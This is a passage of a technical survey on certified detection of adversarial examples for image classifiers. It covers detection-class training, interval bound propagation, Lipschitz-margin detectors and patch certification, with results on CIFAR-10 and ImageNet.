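*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes an early certified classifier that can also serve as a detector. The network is trained so that one can often prove that no change to an image within a set size limit would alter the network's label. Rejecting every input for which this proof fails catches all adversarial examples within that limit, but it also rejects some clean images.

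Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, built detection into the training by adding an extra class. This resembles the outlier class, but comes with a guarantee. Let *z* be the network's scores, *y* the correct class and *a* the detection class. The network is certified on an image *x* if

$$\max\big(z_y(x'),\,z_a(x')\big)\;\ge\;z_k(x')$$

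for every wrong class *k* and every *x′* whose pixel values differ from those of *x* by at most ε. The correct class may win in one part of this region and the detection class in another, as long as no wrong class wins anywhere.

Nobody can test every *x′*, so the method uses interval bound propagation to compute bounds that hold for all of them at once. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, if *u* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *v* between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*u* − *v* lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

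The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide because the method doesn't account for how units depend on one another. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval bounds show only that it lies between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so an image can fail the test even if no attack on it would work.

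The final step has to allow for the correct class and the detection class taking turns. The larger of two numbers is never less than their weighted average, so it is enough to find a weight η between 0 and 1 for which

$$\eta\,z_y+(1-\eta)\,z_a-z_k\;\ge\;0$$

throughout the computed ranges. Suppose a unit *t* in the second-to-last layer ranges from 0 to 1, and the scores are 2*t* for the correct class, 2 − 2*t* for the detection class and 0.9 for a wrong class. Neither of the first two always beats 0.9. But with η = ½ their average is always 1, so the wrong class can never win.

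### Several detection classes

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any number of detection classes. The condition stays the same, except that the maximum includes the scores of all the detection classes.

An example with points on a line shows the benefit of a second detection class. Clean points cluster around 0 and adversarial points around −10 and 10. A linear detector with one detection class can cut off only one side, so it misses half of the adversarial points. Adding a second detection class lets it cut off both sides, which reduces the total error from about 34% to less than 1%.

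Extra detection classes don't let a network draw any new boundaries, because a network with one detection class and an additional layer could draw the same ones. They help because they avoid the additional layer, and interval bounds become wider with every layer. In a small test with 400 points, the verifier failed on 13 points for a two-layer network with two detection classes and on 21 for an equivalent three-layer network with one.

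On CIFAR-10, small networks improved with up to four detection classes and then got worse. With ten, they did worse than with one. Several of the classes caught the same adversarial examples, which Baharlouei and colleagues fixed by penalizing classes that the network hardly uses.

The table shows results for deeper networks on CIFAR-10. Verified error is the share of images that the method could not certify. The column headings give the largest change allowed to each colour value, on the 0–255 scale.

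| Method | Clean error, limit 8 | Verified error, limit 8 | Clean error, limit 16 | Verified error, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection class | 50.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| One detection class | 55.6% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| Several detection classes | 56.7% | 61.5% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| The same, with tighter bounds | 56.7% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 62.8% |

Networks with these guarantees are much less accurate on clean images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label more than 90% of clean images correctly, while the networks with detection classes labeled about 44% correctly at a limit of 8 and 34% at a limit of 16. Adding the first detection class lowered verified error by 4.8 points but raised clean error by 5.1 points at the smaller limit, and it lowered both at the larger limit.

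β-CROWN, a slower method that splits the problem into cases, gave tighter bounds. It certified about 4% more of the images at a limit of 8 without any change to the network, so some of the verified error comes from the weakness of the proof method rather than of the network.

With several detection classes, verified error at a limit of 16 is lower than clean error. This is possible because the condition doesn't require the network to accept the clean image. An image that the network rejects both before and after the attack counts as a clean error but also as certified. Under Tramèr's stricter definition, the system would fail on that image.

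Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.3% of images at a limit of 8, for a network with almost the same clean error as the one in the table. No attack should exceed the verified error of the network in the table, which is 57.6%, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions of error or come from different networks.

Tramèr compared the results for a system with one detection class with those of the best certified classifier. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a distortion limit of 4 and 33% at a limit of 8. The system with a detection class had nearly the same accuracy at twice those limits, with 37% at 8 and 32% at 16. This is close to what the theorem suggests, that detection works at about twice the distortion that classification can handle.

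### Certified detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to give guarantees for networks that nobody trained for the purpose. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the outputs by more than *L* × *d*. Let *q* be the lead of the top class over the runner-up. If a change of L2 length *d* turns a clean image *x* into an adversarial example *x̂*, then

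$$q(\hat x)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,d-q(x)$$

The correct class leads the wrong one by at least *q*(*x*) on the original input and trails it by at least *q*(*x̂*) on the adversarial example. The gap between their scores therefore changes by at least *q*(*x*) + *q*(*x̂*), and a change of length *d* to the input can change the gap by at most √2 *Ld*. Since *q*(*x*) is never negative, *q*(*x̂*) is at most √2 *L*ε for every adversarial example within ε, so a detector that flags every input with a lead of √2 *L*ε or less will catch them all.

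They tested this on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The detector caught every adversarial example, as the proof requires. The false positive rate was 10.5% at an L2 limit of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues report that this is much better than flagging every input whose label SortNet can't certify within ε, which gave a false positive rate of 59% at a limit of 0.3. But the two rules are the same test under the paper's own formulas, so the difference must come from how the certified distance was calculated.

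For ordinary networks, the known bounds on *L* are too loose to be useful. The simpler of their two detectors therefore estimates *L* by attacking the input *z* itself. It takes up to ten steps within a distance of ε, arrives at a point *z′*, and measures how far the lead of the original label has fallen. Putting this estimate into their test gives

$$q(z)+q(z')\;\le\;q(z)-q(z')$$

which holds exactly when *q*(*z′*) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector flags an input if a short attack can change its label or bring it to a tie. This is essentially Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary rule with γ = ε. An adversarial example always has a differently labelled point within ε, namely the clean original, so a perfect search would never miss one. A ten-step search might.

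The detector raises false alarms because it flags any clean image whose label a small change could alter. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the false positive rate was 29.5% when the limit on the size of the change was 0.1, and 74.8% when it was 0.3. The Carlini–Wagner attack's average distortion in the 2017 re-test lay between these two limits, so a detector with a limit large enough to cover typical attacks would reject a large share of clean images. Adversarial training helps by moving clean images away from the decision boundary. At a limit of 0.5, it cut the false positive rate of the second, more elaborate detector from 93.6% to 32.2%.

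On ImageNet, the second detector caught all the adversarial examples made for one network with L2 distortion limited to 0.1, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. But a distortion of 0.1 spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 colour values changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

The detectors caught every adversarial example in the CIFAR-10 tests on the ordinary network, and Zhang and colleagues count 62% to 83% of these detections as formally certified, depending on the limit and the detector. Checking whether a detection is certified requires the clean original, which a defender doesn't have, so in use nobody could tell which detections the proof covers. An attacker might also look for images that it doesn't cover. An attack designed with the detectors in mind evaded them on none of the CIFAR-10 images and at most 2.8% of the ImageNet ones. However, this attack only maximized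 confidence in the wrong label and did not directly target the ten-step search.

Another approach gives only a probabilistic guarantee. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to model how close images of different classes come to each other inside the network. Under the paper's assumptions, if the distortion stays within a computed limit, the system abstains on an altered training image with a chosen probability. But that probability applies to randomly drawn images, and an attacker can choose which image to alter.

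Certified detection of adversarial patches has developed separately. A typical detector classifies many copies of an image, each with a different region covered, and raises a warning if the labels disagree. If the regions are chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, that copy contains none of the attacker's pixels. So if the clean image gets the right label under every cover, any patch that produces a wrong label will also produce a disagreement.

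*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) aims to extend such guarantees to images whose covered copies don't all get the same label, and tests its method on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. False alarms are a problem here too. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), which instead tries to recover the correct label, criticises certified detectors for using their fallback too often.
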